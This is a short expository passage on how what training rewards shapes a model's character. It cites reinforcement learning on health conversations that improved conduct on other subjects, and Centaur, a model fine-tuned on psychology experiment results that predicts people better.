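What the training rewards probably matters a great deal. When Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used health conversations in reinforcement learning, the model's conduct improved on other subjects too. A correct proof contains much less information about character than a kind answer to a frightened patient. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. Fine-tuning made it better at predicting people by 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments unlike those in its training.
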